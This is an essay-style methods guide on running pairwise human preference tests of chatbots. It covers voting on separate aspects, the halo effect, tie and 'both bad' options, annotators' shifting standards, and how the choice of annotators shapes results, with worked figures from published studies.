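Factor analysis groups qualities that people rate alike, but those qualities may still be different. It would group accuracy with clarity if the most accurate systems in the pilot also wrote most clearly, or if a good first impression raised every rating. Its results justify asking about only one of "usefulness" and "effectiveness", but they are a poor reason to drop truthfulness from a test of medical advice.

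### How many to ask, and in what words

For most tests, an overall vote and two to four aspects should be enough. The best way to shorten a longer list is to run a small pilot. If annotators vote on 50 pairs, and their votes on relevance and helpfulness favour the same response in 46 of them, the second question adds very little. Aspects don't always overlap this much. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) compared human scores on different criteria across several tasks, and most correlations were below 0.5. The highest, 0.76, was between how interesting and how enjoyable a dialogue was. Extra aspects also make it more likely that some result will be significant by chance, and the analysis has to correct for this.

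Each question should cover one comparison that the annotator can make. A bad example is the question in *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) that had crowdworkers rate the "overall quality of the utterance in terms of its grammatical correctness and fluency". Overall quality is much broader than grammar, and a sentence can be grammatical without being fluent. An annotator who reads a fluent but false sentence has to guess whether to rate its overall quality or its fluency. The first question in the CEM test has a milder version of this fault because it combines coherence in content with relevance to the context.

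*Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) offers a good example of wording. Two researchers read pairs of dialogues and chose the one in which, as the user, they would be "more likely to come back and talk to the system again". The question asks them to imagine a single decision and needs no definition of quality. It asks about overall preference, but aspect questions can be just as concrete.

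*PRIMEAPE* asks only which response is more truthful, but annotators can interpret this in different ways. Suppose one response makes 20 claims, two of them false, and the other makes four claims, one of them false. The first has more false claims, but the second has a higher proportion of them. Annotators who compare totals will disagree with those who compare proportions, even if they all find the same errors. The instructions should therefore specify a rule. In many settings, the most useful rule is probably to prefer the response that would do less harm to someone who believed all of it.

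### What a high tie rate on an aspect can mean

*PRIMEAPE* is the most detailed recent example of voting by aspect. Mikhailov and colleagues translated 20 of their 125 English prompts into six other languages. Five systems answered each prompt, which gave ten pairs per prompt. A team of 15 annotators from the data company Toloka voted on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote two or three sentences to justify each vote. They rejected 245 unsuitable pairs, which left 2,205 pairs and 11,025 votes. The table shows the percentage of votes that were ties.

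| Language | Pairs | Relevance | Naturalness | Truthfulness | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,242 | 52.4 | 46.5 | 85.7 | 96.0 | 13.8 |
| Urdu | 200 | 41.5 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 99.0 | 33.5 |
| Norwegian | 174 | 64.9 | 24.7 | 69.0 | 87.9 | 10.9 |
| Hindi | 200 | 9.5 | 2.5 | 46.0 | 85.5 | 2.0 |
| Yoruba | 200 | 23.0 | 15.5 | 28.0 | 92.5 | 16.5 |
| Spanish | 86 | 29.1 | 12.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 5.8 |
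| French | 103 | 4.9 | 95.1 | 89.3 | 99.0 | 4.9 |
| All | 2,205 | 42.7 | 38.4 | 72.4 | 94.6 | 13.8 |

In 225 pairs (10.2%), one specific aspect favoured one response and another favoured the other. Such a conflict requires at least two decisive votes on specific aspects, and the average pair had only 1.5 across the four extra questions, so many pairs could not show one.

A tie on an aspect can mean that the responses are equal on it, as when two sets of instructions for sewing on a button are both correct. It can also mean that the prompt did not test that aspect, which is the most likely explanation for the safety ties. The prompts covered topics such as polar bears and a poem for Women's Day, and the guidelines required annotators to reject any pair in which a system refused to answer. Petrova and colleagues suggest something similar for HUMAINE, where people chose their own topics and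 65% of votes on trust, ethics and safety were ties, compared with 10% of overall votes.

The third possibility is that the annotator could not check. Mikhailov and colleagues reduced this problem by offering an "I am not sure" button and by having annotators reject pairs that required specialist knowledge or more than 15 minutes of fact-checking. However, the rejected pairs are also the most likely to contain an error that is hard to spot, so removing them may have raised the share of ties on truthfulness. Annotators rejected about half of the Spanish and French pairs, and the remaining pairs in those languages had the highest shares of truthfulness ties. *PARIKSHA* instructed annotators to choose "both are equal" if they could not analyse a pair, so a tie in its data can mean either that the annotator judged the outputs equal or that the annotator could not judge them.

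Tie rates also depend on the annotators' habits. The Spanish and French responses came from the same five systems and began from the same 20 prompts, yet ties on naturalness were 12.8% in Spanish and 95.1% in French. Differences between the systems' outputs can hardly explain so large a gap. With 15 people covering seven languages, one or two annotators may account for most of it, especially since naturalness was defined as "more human-like", which is very open to interpretation. Each pair had only one annotator, so the votes aren't enough to confirm this.

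To check whether the prompts gave a quality a chance to show, researchers can offer annotators a "not applicable" option. PRISM, a set of conversations in which people rated responses from 21 systems, did this for ratings of the chosen response. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that participants used the option in 21% of free conversations when asked whether the response reflected their values. If few prompts test an aspect, researchers can add some that do, such as questions about drug doses to test safety, and report those results separately.

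Researchers can check whether annotators detect differences by adding pairs with a known one, such as 20 pairs in which the responses are identical except for one false date. If annotators choose the correct response in 17 of these, most truthfulness ties elsewhere probably reflect responses that are about equally accurate. If they call 12 of the 20 a tie, they are missing errors or not looking for them, and the tie rate is weak evidence of how the systems compare.

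### The halo effect

People who like something tend to rate it highly on everything. This is called the halo effect, and the psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920. In a preference test, an annotator's general impression of each response can influence their vote on every aspect. A system might win on coherence, empathy and informativeness because people liked its empathy, and a reader would wrongly treat the three wins as separate findings.

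Hosking and colleagues provided early evidence of this in language model evaluation in 2023. One group of crowdworkers checked responses for ten types of error, and a separate group rated overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusals lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered it much less, so a system could score well overall despite them.

As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues paired some prompts with responses to a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked these responses down for relevance, but also for factual errors and self-contradiction, neither of which depends on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people decided the response was bad and then expected it to contain errors. The factuality ratings may have a simpler explanation, since a summary of the wrong article can reasonably strike a reader as false. The instructions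 did say to judge facts regardless of the request, but some people may have missed this. The contradiction ratings are harder to explain this way.

A second experiment tested the effect of a confident tone. Hosking and colleagues instructed systems to answer either cautiously or authoritatively and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers. They also checked a sample of the responses themselves. The table shows the percentage of responses marked as containing factual errors, excluding refusals.

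| Instruction to the system | Crowdworkers (%) | Authors of the study (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the authors found the most. The authors' ordering is uncertain because their percentages match samples of only about 50 to 60 responses per row, and because the cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. But the gap between the authors and the crowdworkers in the bottom row is far too large to be chance. Part of it may arise because the study generally took the most common answer among several crowdworkers, so one person who looked up a claim could be outvoted by three who hadn't.

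The systems in that study are obsolete, but later research has found similar patterns. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, which could hide factual mistakes. The Arena voters' dislike of responses that admit limits is also consistent with this pattern, but such responses often leave the question unanswered, and people may dislike that more than the modest tone.

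Chen and colleagues reanalysed ratings from 1,396 PRISM participants and found that people perceived longer responses as more "factual and informative". The density of numbers and names, a rough measure of how much information the text contained, made almost no difference. The wording partly explains this result, because the question combined two qualities, and a longer response may be more informative even if it is no more accurate.

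The same study also shows that aspect ratings reflect more than a halo effect. Systems that did well on one of the seven attributes tended to do well on the others, as expected from a halo effect. But after Chen and colleagues removed the effect of this general quality, the remaining differences were still meaningful. People who said beforehand that an attribute mattered to them gave relatively high ratings to systems that *other* people had found strong on it.

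*PRIMEAPE* also provides evidence that its annotators did not just copy their overall impression into every answer. Ties were five times as common on truthfulness as overall, whereas copying would have made them about equally common. The annotators had training, time and a tie option, any of which may have helped, but there was no comparison group without them.

### Keeping the aspects apart

The most thorough remedy is to give each annotator only one aspect. Hosking and colleagues did a version of this by barring annotators who checked for errors from also giving overall scores. This takes much more time, because each annotator has to read the whole pair to answer a single question. Suppose reading a pair takes three minutes and answering each question takes half a minute. With 100 pairs, four questions and three votes per question, the work takes 25 hours in total if each annotator answers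 all four questions, and 70 hours if each answers only one.

Assigning aspects to separate groups also doesn't stop an annotator from forming a general impression while reading. Hiding information can be more effective. In *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), systems turned structured data about restaurants into sentences. Crowdworkers judged naturalness without seeing the data, so they couldn't penalize a sentence for getting the facts wrong. Similarly, annotators can often judge the fluency of a chatbot's response without seeing the prompt, but they can't judge its relevance. A reasonable compromise is to use a separate group only for the aspect that the study's main claim depends on.

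If the same people answer every question, the order of the questions matters. Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from two groups, one that gave only an overall score and one that checked for errors first. In almost every case, the second group's scores were more strongly related to the errors. The top two systems also switched places. Falcon 40B led MPT 30B by 3.79 to 3.76 in the first group, while MPT led by 3.77 to 3.66 in the second. These gaps are small and could be chance, but the switch makes sense because MPT had fewer errors of most kinds.

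A test meant to predict what ordinary users will choose should ask for the overall vote first and not let annotators change it later, though they may then use the aspect votes to justify their choice. A test meant to produce a careful verdict, for example on legal advice, can reasonably ask about the aspects first, so that annotators consider accuracy before they decide.

Requiring a reason for each vote gives supervisors something to check and makes careless answers easier to spot. In *PARIKSHA*, annotators recorded 20 to 35 seconds of speech per pair to explain their choice. But a reason is weak evidence of what caused the vote. Chen and colleagues found that people's reasons reflected the qualities they perceived more than measurable features of the text. Someone who writes "it was more informative" may believe this and still have been responding to length. Specific comments were more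 revealing than general ones, since participants who asked for shorter answers gave less weight to length when rating later responses.

Reasons are most useful when they have to include something another person can check, such as the false sentence and a source that contradicts it, which the annotator of the Chris Tucker pair gave. By contrast, *PRIMEAPE*'s annotators must have written roughly 40,000 words to explain that neither response was harmful. Asking for a reason on a random fifth of all votes reduces this work without encouraging ties. Requiring reasons only for decisive votes would encourage them, because a tie would become the quickest way to finish.

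For truthfulness, giving annotators more time probably helps more than asking them for written reasons. Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but paid £0.60 per pair. At the median wage they report, a little over £13 an hour, this works out to less than three minutes to check two responses for ten types of error, so it's not surprising that the workers missed so much.

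Dividing responses into separate claims makes them easier to check. It also settles in advance whether to use the number or the share of false claims. In *Truth in Contrast* (2026), two annotators with web access labelled individual claims in short biographies and agreed on 88% of the 109 English claims. However, the sample was small and both annotators had co-written the paper.

Help from a language model may also improve fact-checking. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared different ways of labelling pairs with an existing set of human labels. On pairs with relatively uncontroversial answers, unassisted people matched the existing labels 81% of the time, compared with 87% for people and language models combined. On more subjective pairs the figures were 76% and 77%, so the help was mainly useful where there was something to look up. The assisting model should not be related to either system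 in the test, because Mikhailov and colleagues found that automated judges often favoured responses from their own model family, and an assistant might pass on the same bias.

Specialists know more but can still make mistakes. *DeepFact* (2026) planted errors in research reports written by AI systems, including invented references and conclusions that went beyond the evidence, and found that experts were unreliable at verifying the claims. In the study of questions about academic papers, the experts compared answers closely with the text but didn't check the citations, perhaps because they didn't know that language models invent them.

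Untrained crowdworkers can do much worse on long texts. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% passed an attention check designed to be easy, after the researchers had spent almost £800 and run several pilots. It is sensible to have specialists check the claims and people like the intended users judge tone, clarity and overall preference. The specialists should get a list of what to check that includes citations.

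### Combining aspects into one score

An average of the results for several aspects depends on how much weight each aspect gets. A simple average weights them equally, even if nobody has decided that they matter equally.

| Aspect | A wins | B wins | Ties | Net preference for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 30 | 40 | 30 | −10% |
| Naturalness | 20 | 60 | 20 | −40% |
| Truthfulness | 30 | 5 | 65 | +25% |
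| Safety | 3 | 1 | 96 | +2% |

The simple average is about −6%, so B wins. If truthfulness counts for half and the other three aspects share the rest equally, the result is +4.5% and A wins. Neither calculation is more objective. The simple average gives a more natural tone the same weight as a more accurate answer, which few people would accept for medical advice.

The choice of questions changes the weights too. If the researcher adds a question on fluency and annotators answer it exactly as they answered naturalness, B's lead grows from 6% to 13%, although the new answers add no information about either system. Ties also change the weights. In *PRIMEAPE*, 61.6% of votes on naturalness were decisive but only 5.4% of votes on safety were, so naturalness could move an average of net preferences about eleven times as far as safety could. A system that gave a dangerous answer once in 50 prompts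 would have only a slightly lower average.

The overall vote partly avoids these problems because annotators weigh the qualities themselves, but they weigh them differently and may overlook errors. Researchers can estimate the average weights by testing how well the aspect votes predict the overall vote, much as Hosking and colleagues did with errors. But if the same people cast both kinds of vote, the halo effect will make the aspects look more influential than they are.

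It is usually best to report each aspect separately, next to the overall vote. If a decision requires a single number, the decision-makers should set the aspect weights before they see the results and check whether other reasonable weights would change the winner. For safety and truthfulness, a minimum standard often makes more sense than a weight. For example, a hospital could require a new system to be no less truthful than the old one, within a margin fixed in advance, before considering naturalness.

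## Whether to allow a tie, and what a tie means

Annotators often see no meaningful difference between two responses. Some tests make them pick one anyway, others let them choose a tie, and some sites also make them say whether the tied responses are equally good or equally bad. These formats can produce different win rates from the same opinions.

| Format | Options | What the votes record | Main weakness |
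|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A, B | Which way each annotator leans, however slightly | Indifferent annotators look the same as those with a preference |
| Three options | A, B, tie | How often annotators see no difference that matters | A tie has several meanings, and it is a quick way to avoid effort |
| Four options | A, B, tie, both bad | How often neither response is acceptable | A both-bad vote hides which response was better |
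| Graded scale | Much better, slightly better, about the same | How strong each preference is | People use "slightly" and "much" differently |

### What forced choice hides

Forced choice gets a direction from every vote, including weak leanings that annotators might otherwise not report. This makes it a reasonable format for ranking systems. But nobody can tell afterwards how many annotators were indifferent. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, proved that forced-choice votes can't reveal this share. If indifferent annotators pick system A with probability *a*, then:

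A's win rate = share who prefer A + *a* × share who are indifferent

Many combinations give the same result. In the table, indifferent annotators choose at random, so *a* is one half.

| Prefer A | Indifferent | Prefer B | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| 35% | 50% | 15% | 60% |
| 20% | 80% | 0% | 60% |

A company thinking of replacing B with A would want to know which row describes its users. In the top row, 40% of them would get a system they like less. In the bottom row, none would, and most would have no preference.

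Forced choice still preserves the gap between A and B, which is 20 points in every row, as long as the indifferent annotators choose at random. If they don't, the results can show an overall preference that doesn't exist. Suppose half of the annotators are indifferent and the other half split evenly between A and B. If 60% of the indifferent ones choose A because its responses are longer, A gets 25% + 0.6 × 50% = 55% of the votes. With 1,000 independent votes, that is about three standard errors above 50%.

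In consumer research, the 2012 edition of ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test*, which is no longer current, allows both forced choice and a "no preference" option. Under forced choice, respondents with no preference should select a sample at random and can say so in a comment. If there is a "no preference" option, researchers should report the share who chose it, however they count those answers. This reporting rule also makes sense for tests of chatbots.

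### Whether people use the tie option

A tie option only helps if people use it when they should. Food researchers have tested whether they do with "placebo pairs", two samples of the same product presented as if they might differ. In *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, a study of more than 2,000 consumers, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003) proposed using the answers to such pairs as the baseline for "no preference".

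*Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2008) compared three response formats using potato chips, orange juice and chocolate chip cookies. One format asked directly which sample people preferred and included a "no preference" option. The other two used scales, one with nine points for liking and one with six points that combined liking with intention to buy. Most consumers reported a preference between identical samples. The scales produced slightly fewer of these false preferences than the direct question. The six-point scale produced the fewest, which Kim and colleagues attribute to its having fewer categories. Two identical cookies are more likely to get the same score when there are fewer scores to choose from.

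*Biases in paired preference tests* (Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues, 2019) describes a later experiment in which participants compared identical samples of grapefruit juice. Only 24% of American and 9% of Japanese participants chose "no preference". The rest reported a preference that the juice could not have caused. The gap between the two countries also means that one population's tie rate is a poor guide to another's.

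One likely reason is that asking people which sample they prefer implies that there is something to prefer. Researchers can use placebo pairs to find and remove people who avoid answering "no preference", as Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011) describe in *Paired Preference Tests*, but this often leaves only 20–35% of the sample. *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics* used unusual instructions and questions to push people towards "no preference", and 80–90% of the sample remained. Rewording the task seems to have helped much more than changing the scale in the 2008 experiment, although the studies measured the effect differently.

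These results may not carry over directly to chatbots. Readers can see when two texts are identical, whereas a person sipping two cups of the same juice may taste a difference. The incentives also differ, because a paid annotator with 200 long pairs to read may find that "tie" is the fastest answer and the hardest for a supervisor to prove wrong. A language model test could therefore have too many ties, rather than too few as in a food test.

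Researchers can check for both problems. Pairs with a planted error reveal annotators who vote tie to save effort. Two responses from the same system to the same prompt are the nearest equivalent of a placebo pair. If annotators pick a winner in 70% of these pairs, a similar share of decisive votes between systems A and B is not evidence that the systems differ, because chance variation between individual responses could account for all of it. The evidence would then have to come from whether the decisive votes favour one system.

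A tie option may also make the work less tiring. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) included a "not sure" button for crowdworkers comparing images. It cites earlier image research in which this option reduced stress and fatigue, and a hearing study which concluded that forcing a choice might make comparisons less efficient.

### What a tie can mean

Annotators may vote for a tie because the difference between two responses is too small to bother about, rather than because they think the responses are equally good. People rarely consider two different texts exactly equal, and how small the difference must be for them to vote for a tie varies from person to person.

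A simple model shows how much this matters. Each annotator perceives the real difference in quality plus some random error. The annotator votes for whichever output seems better if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold, and otherwise declares a tie. In the table, A is better by 0.3 units and the error has a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold | A wins | Tie | B wins | A's win rate without ties | Net preference |
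|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (forced choice) | 62% | 0% | 38% | 62% | 24% |
| 0.25 | 52% | 19% | 29% | 64% | 23% |
| 1 | 24% | 66% | 10% | 71% | 15% |

The annotators in all three rows perceive the responses the same way. The cautious annotators in the bottom row pick a side only when the difference seems large, which gives A a higher win rate among decisive votes. Most of their votes are ties, so A's net preference is lower. Two tests with very different tie rates can therefore show leads of different sizes even if the systems and the annotators' opinions are the same.

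As with votes on a single aspect, a tie can also mean that the annotator couldn't judge, and no later analysis can reliably separate such ties from the others. The simplest solution is a separate "cannot judge" button, like the "I am not sure" button in *PRIMEAPE*.

Another possible cause is the prompt. If a user asks for the capital of France, a strong system and a weak one will both answer Paris. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested whether ties on Arena depend more on the prompt or on how evenly matched the systems are. Their three datasets contained about 106,000 votes on text chats, 24,000 on answers that used web search and 30,000 on chats involving images. Roughly 30–40% of the votes in each were ties.

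GPT-4.1 rated 3,000 of the prompts for difficulty and subjectivity on a scale from 0 to 5. Draws were more likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty (risk ratio 1.37) and on those rated 0 for subjectivity (1.35). A risk ratio compares two probabilities, so if 35% of votes on other prompts were draws, a ratio of 1.37 would mean 48% on the very easy ones. Draws were less likely on the most subjective prompts, perhaps because people react more strongly to creative writing. The other ratings made no significant difference.

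Across all 106,000 text votes, the gap between two systems' ratings made almost no difference to how often voters chose a draw. Even for the widest tenth of gaps, draws were only 4–11% less likely. This suggests that a draw doesn't mean the two systems are equally good, because if it did, draws should be much more common between systems with similar ratings.

Tang and colleagues then tested what happens if a ranking ignores draws. Rating systems such as Elo process votes in order and adjust both models' ratings after each one. A draw moves the two ratings closer together. The researchers ran four rating systems on the three datasets and had each system predict every vote before updating its ratings. Skipping the update after draws improved prediction accuracy by roughly 1–3% in relative terms, even though draws were still among the votes to be predicted. For example, the accuracy of the Bradley–Terry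 model on the search dataset rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made practically no difference, so the gain did not come simply from using less data.

This is good evidence that a draw on Arena is a poor sign that two *systems* are equal. It doesn't show that the two *responses* were unequal, since systems of very different ability can give equally good answers to an easy question. The paper doesn't explain whether its draws include both-bad votes. They probably do, because in an Arena log from 2023–24, ties made up 18.7% of votes and both-bad votes 17.0%, or about 36% together. If so, the draws combine easy prompts on which both systems succeeded with hard ones on which both failed. That may be why difficulty had no clear effect above the lowest rating.

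A smaller test may have good reason to keep its ties. Arena's ranking is meant to show which system is stronger in general, and a tie on a question about the capital of France doesn't help with that. But if a company tests two systems on its customers' real questions, and 60% of the votes are ties because most of the questions are easy, then most customers won't notice which system they get. That may be the most useful result. To find out how the systems differ on harder work, the researcher should add harder prompts and report the tie rate separately for each level of difficulty.

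### Why "both bad" needs its own question

A "both bad" button separates ties in which both responses succeed from those in which both fail. However, it combines two judgements in one vote, because annotators must compare the responses and also decide whether each is acceptable by their own standard. An annotator who thinks that A is poor and B is terrible clearly prefers A, but that preference isn't recorded if they click "both bad".

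The standard can also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed votes on Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only pairs of systems with fixed versions, which left 1.26 million votes. The share of both-bad votes averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair of systems it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

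From January to August 2024, the period with the most data, the stronger system won 66.5% of decisive votes, with no upward or downward trend, while the share of both-bad votes rose by 1.91 percentage points a month. The share of ordinary ties didn't change, so the extra both-bad votes replaced decisive ones. In 2023 the stronger system's share of decisive votes fell at first, but that period had few votes and a small set of early systems.

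Rising standards are the most plausible explanation, since much better systems kept appearing. Chen and colleagues found a rise of 1.30 points a month even on easy English prompts with a single turn, which is evidence against the most natural alternative, that people began asking harder questions. But the log contains only labels for features such as complexity, not the prompts themselves, so people may still have been choosing harder questions in ways the labels missed. The rise didn't come only from fussier people joining the site, because voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, using an identifier based on their network address, became harsher by 1.90 points a month. People who joined later were also harsher in their first vote. We can't tell from the votes whether people wanted more from a response or had become better at spotting its faults.

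This drift can make an unchanged system look worse. Suppose A wins 60% of decisive votes against B in each of two tests held several months apart, and there are no ordinary ties. If both-bad votes rise from 15% to 23%, A's share of all votes falls from 51% to 46%. Someone who saw only those two shares might think that A had got worse or B had caught up.

Tests should ask separately which response is better and whether the responses are good enough. Chen and colleagues suggest a forced choice plus a judgement of acceptability for every pair, so that an annotator can record both that A is better and that neither response is good enough. In food research, *Consumer Perceptions and Acceptability of Traditional Dishes* similarly combined a preference test with a five-point liking scale, because people may prefer one of two dishes while disliking both.

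However, ASTM advises against asking anything beyond the preference question, except for open comments, because the first answer may bias later ones. It recommends separate tests for acceptance. Showing every chatbot response a second time to different people would be expensive. A cheaper plan is to ask the acceptability question after the vote and have other annotators judge a small sample of responses one at a time. If the two acceptance rates are very different, the separate judgements are the ones to trust.

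A team that repeats its test should also include some of the same pairs each time, with the same prompts and responses. If the acceptance rate for these fixed pairs drops from 80% to 72%, the annotators have become stricter by about 8 points, and the team can adjust the results for new responses to account for this. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this correction on 18 systems. They estimated the monthly change from pairs that didn't involve a given system and subtracted it from that system's results, which reduced the average drift from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

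### Disagreement about ties

When annotators disagree about a pair, they often disagree about whether to call it a tie rather than about which response is better. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, had people compare 120 pairs to check automated judges against human votes. They dropped one of the six annotators, who agreed less with the rest. In 63% of the cases where two of the remaining five gave different answers about a pair, one had voted tie and the other had picked a side.

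That figure is less striking than it looks. These annotators chose a tie 23% of the time. If they had voted at random, choosing a tie at that rate and splitting their other votes evenly between the two responses, 54% of their disagreements would still have involved a tie. The agreement coefficients are better evidence. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.47 with ties included, while Cohen's kappa, a coefficient for two annotators, averaged 0.68 on pairs where neither chose a tie.

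Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) found a similar pattern in *Who Pays More for Safety?* when they compared an automated judge with three people, each of whom judged about 100 pairs in their native language. When neither the judge nor the person voted for a tie, they chose the same response 88–93% of the time.

Removing the tie option would not necessarily raise agreement to these levels. These figures come from the easier pairs, because two people are most likely to both pick a side when the difference is obvious. Without ties, annotators would also have to choose on hard pairs, and many of their disagreements about ties would probably become disagreements about the winner. A researcher with low agreement should first count how many disagreements involve a tie. If most do, clearer instructions about ties may help. If annotators often choose opposite responses, they probably value different things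 or are making mistakes.

### Graded scales and how long preferences last

A graded scale lets annotators report a small difference without treating it like a large one, but researchers may be tempted to turn the labels into numbers. Suppose annotators find A slightly better in six pairs and B much better in four. A wins 60% of the votes. With one point for "slightly" and two for "much", B wins 8 to 6. This result depends on counting a strong preference as two weak ones, so it is safer to report how many votes fell in each category.

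*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether graded preferences last. Participants compared pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one response in each pair drew on stored personal information. Participants rated each pair on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the comparisons again without seeing their earlier answers.

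| First vote | Same response preferred three days later | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

So participants did not repeat nearly a third of their preferences. This can't be because the responses were almost the same, since the researchers had chosen pairs with substantial differences. The study counted only votes for the same response as consistent, so some participants may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other response. This rule also makes 50% too high a benchmark for guessing. Ties made up 18% of the votes in the main study, and someone who answered at random with that tie rate would repeat an earlier preference only 41% of the time.

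Strong preferences were more consistent on retest, but the evidence is thin. The standard error of the 15-point difference is about 11 points even if all 75 comparisons are independent, and with only ten people they probably aren't. The researchers nevertheless used only the strong preferences to train and test their statistical model, which left 291 of 673 decisive votes. That may be sensible for training a model on clear examples, but discarding weak preferences would be a mistake when comparing two systems, because a system that is usually slightly better could lose nearly all of its wins. Strong votes were also more common in the retest than in the full dataset, and with the full dataset's proportions, overall consistency would be about 65%.

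This instability makes a single vote a less reliable sign of one person's preference. It affects a win rate less, because random changes of mind in both directions partly cancel out across many votes, but they still pull the result towards 50%. If 70% of people have a settled preference for A and the rest for B, but each vote has a 20% chance of going the other way, A wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%, of the votes.

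### Choosing a format and writing the instructions

For most tests of two systems, a good default is to offer A, B, tie and "cannot judge", then ask whether each response is acceptable. When annotators vote tie, the software can ask which response they would choose if they had to, and record both answers. This extra question makes a tie slower than a decisive vote, so annotators can't save time by voting tie. However, they may start avoiding ties, so researchers should check whether the tie rate falls during the work. A graded scale is worth adding when the size of the difference affects the decision, for example when the better system costs more.

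The instructions should explain what a tie is, because annotators will otherwise invent their own rules. The CEM test encouraged annotators to pick a side, so readers can't tell how many of its decisive votes were close to guesses. The following wording would suit a general test of chatbot responses:

- Read both responses to the end. Some pairs have no important difference, and we do not expect you to find one every time.
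- Vote for a response if you can name a difference that would matter to the person who wrote the prompt. The difference can be small.
- If each response is better in a different way, decide which advantage matters more for this prompt. Vote "tie" if you would be equally happy to receive either.
- If both responses are bad but one is less bad, vote for that one. You can mark both as unacceptable in the next question.
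- Do not vote "tie" because you are unsure of the facts. Check them if you can, and choose "cannot judge" if you can't.

The first instruction is meant to counter the pressure that led consumers to report preferences between identical juices. Requiring annotators to name a difference gives them a common threshold, although they will still apply it differently. A short pilot can show how much their use of it varies. If, on the same 40 pairs, one annotator votes tie 5 times and another 20 times, the two should go through the pairs on which they differed, and the researcher should add a few of these to the instructions as examples before the real voting starts.

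## Choosing, training and checking annotators

The right annotators depend on the question the test is meant to answer. A test of a medical chatbot could use doctors, patients, trained staff or crowdworkers. Doctors are more likely to notice a wrong dose, while patients know better whether an explanation makes sense to them. Training and checking annotators won't make up for recruiting a group that can't answer the question.

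| Annotators | What their votes can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Target users | Which response the system's intended users prefer | They may miss errors outside their knowledge |
| Crowdworkers | Which response non-specialists prefer on everyday prompts | Payment per task rewards speed |
| Trained staff | Which response better meets a written standard | They may stop reacting as ordinary users do |
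| Domain experts | Which response is more accurate or more useful professionally | They are slow and expensive, and may value things that users don't |

Annotators can agree well with one another and still be of no use for comparing systems. In SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries by 16 systems, three experts and five crowdworkers rated each summary on the same four qualities. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found that each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers shared a standard. But the correlation between the crowd's average and the experts' average was at most 0.07. The system that wrote a summary accounted for 18–34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, no more than expected by chance. The crowd's ratings depended more on which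 article was being summarized. Expertise may not be the only reason the two groups differed, because the experts also rated in two rounds and could see one another's scores in the second.

### The same conversations judged by four groups

*Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023) compared four groups who judged conversations with four chatbots, all now obsolete. In one group, 46 students chatted with the systems and judged their own conversations. The other groups only read the conversations: eight students, 32 professional annotators from the company Surge, and three developers who had worked on a different chatbot. Each group judged eight qualities, both by rating conversations from 1 to 5 and by choosing between pairs of them. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for overall quality.

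| Who is compared | Ratings | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with each other | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Professional annotators with each other | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Reading students with each other | 0.46 | −0.15 |
| Developers with professional annotators | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Developers with reading students | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Developers with chatting students | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Professional annotators with reading students | 0.27 | 0.38 |
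| Professional annotators with chatting students | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Reading students with chatting students | 0.28 | 0.32 |

The extreme values in the pairwise column come from very little data. Two developers judged the same pair only 11 times, and two reading students only 19 times. Agreement between groups was low in both formats.

Finch and colleagues also measured the gap each group saw between each pair of chatbots. The gaps varied less from group to group with ratings than with pairwise choices, so they recommend ratings. The comparison somewhat favours ratings, because three of the four groups gave at most half as many pairwise judgements as ratings, so chance affects the pairwise results more. They also used a different statistic for each format.

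The developers tended to see larger gaps between the chatbots than the other groups did, and Finch and colleagues advise against using developers to predict what ordinary people will think. The advice is based on only three developers, but it is easy to follow. Finch and colleagues also struggled to recruit students to read other people's chats. Repeated advertisements attracted only eight, though many students were willing to chat with the systems.

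### Experts on professional work

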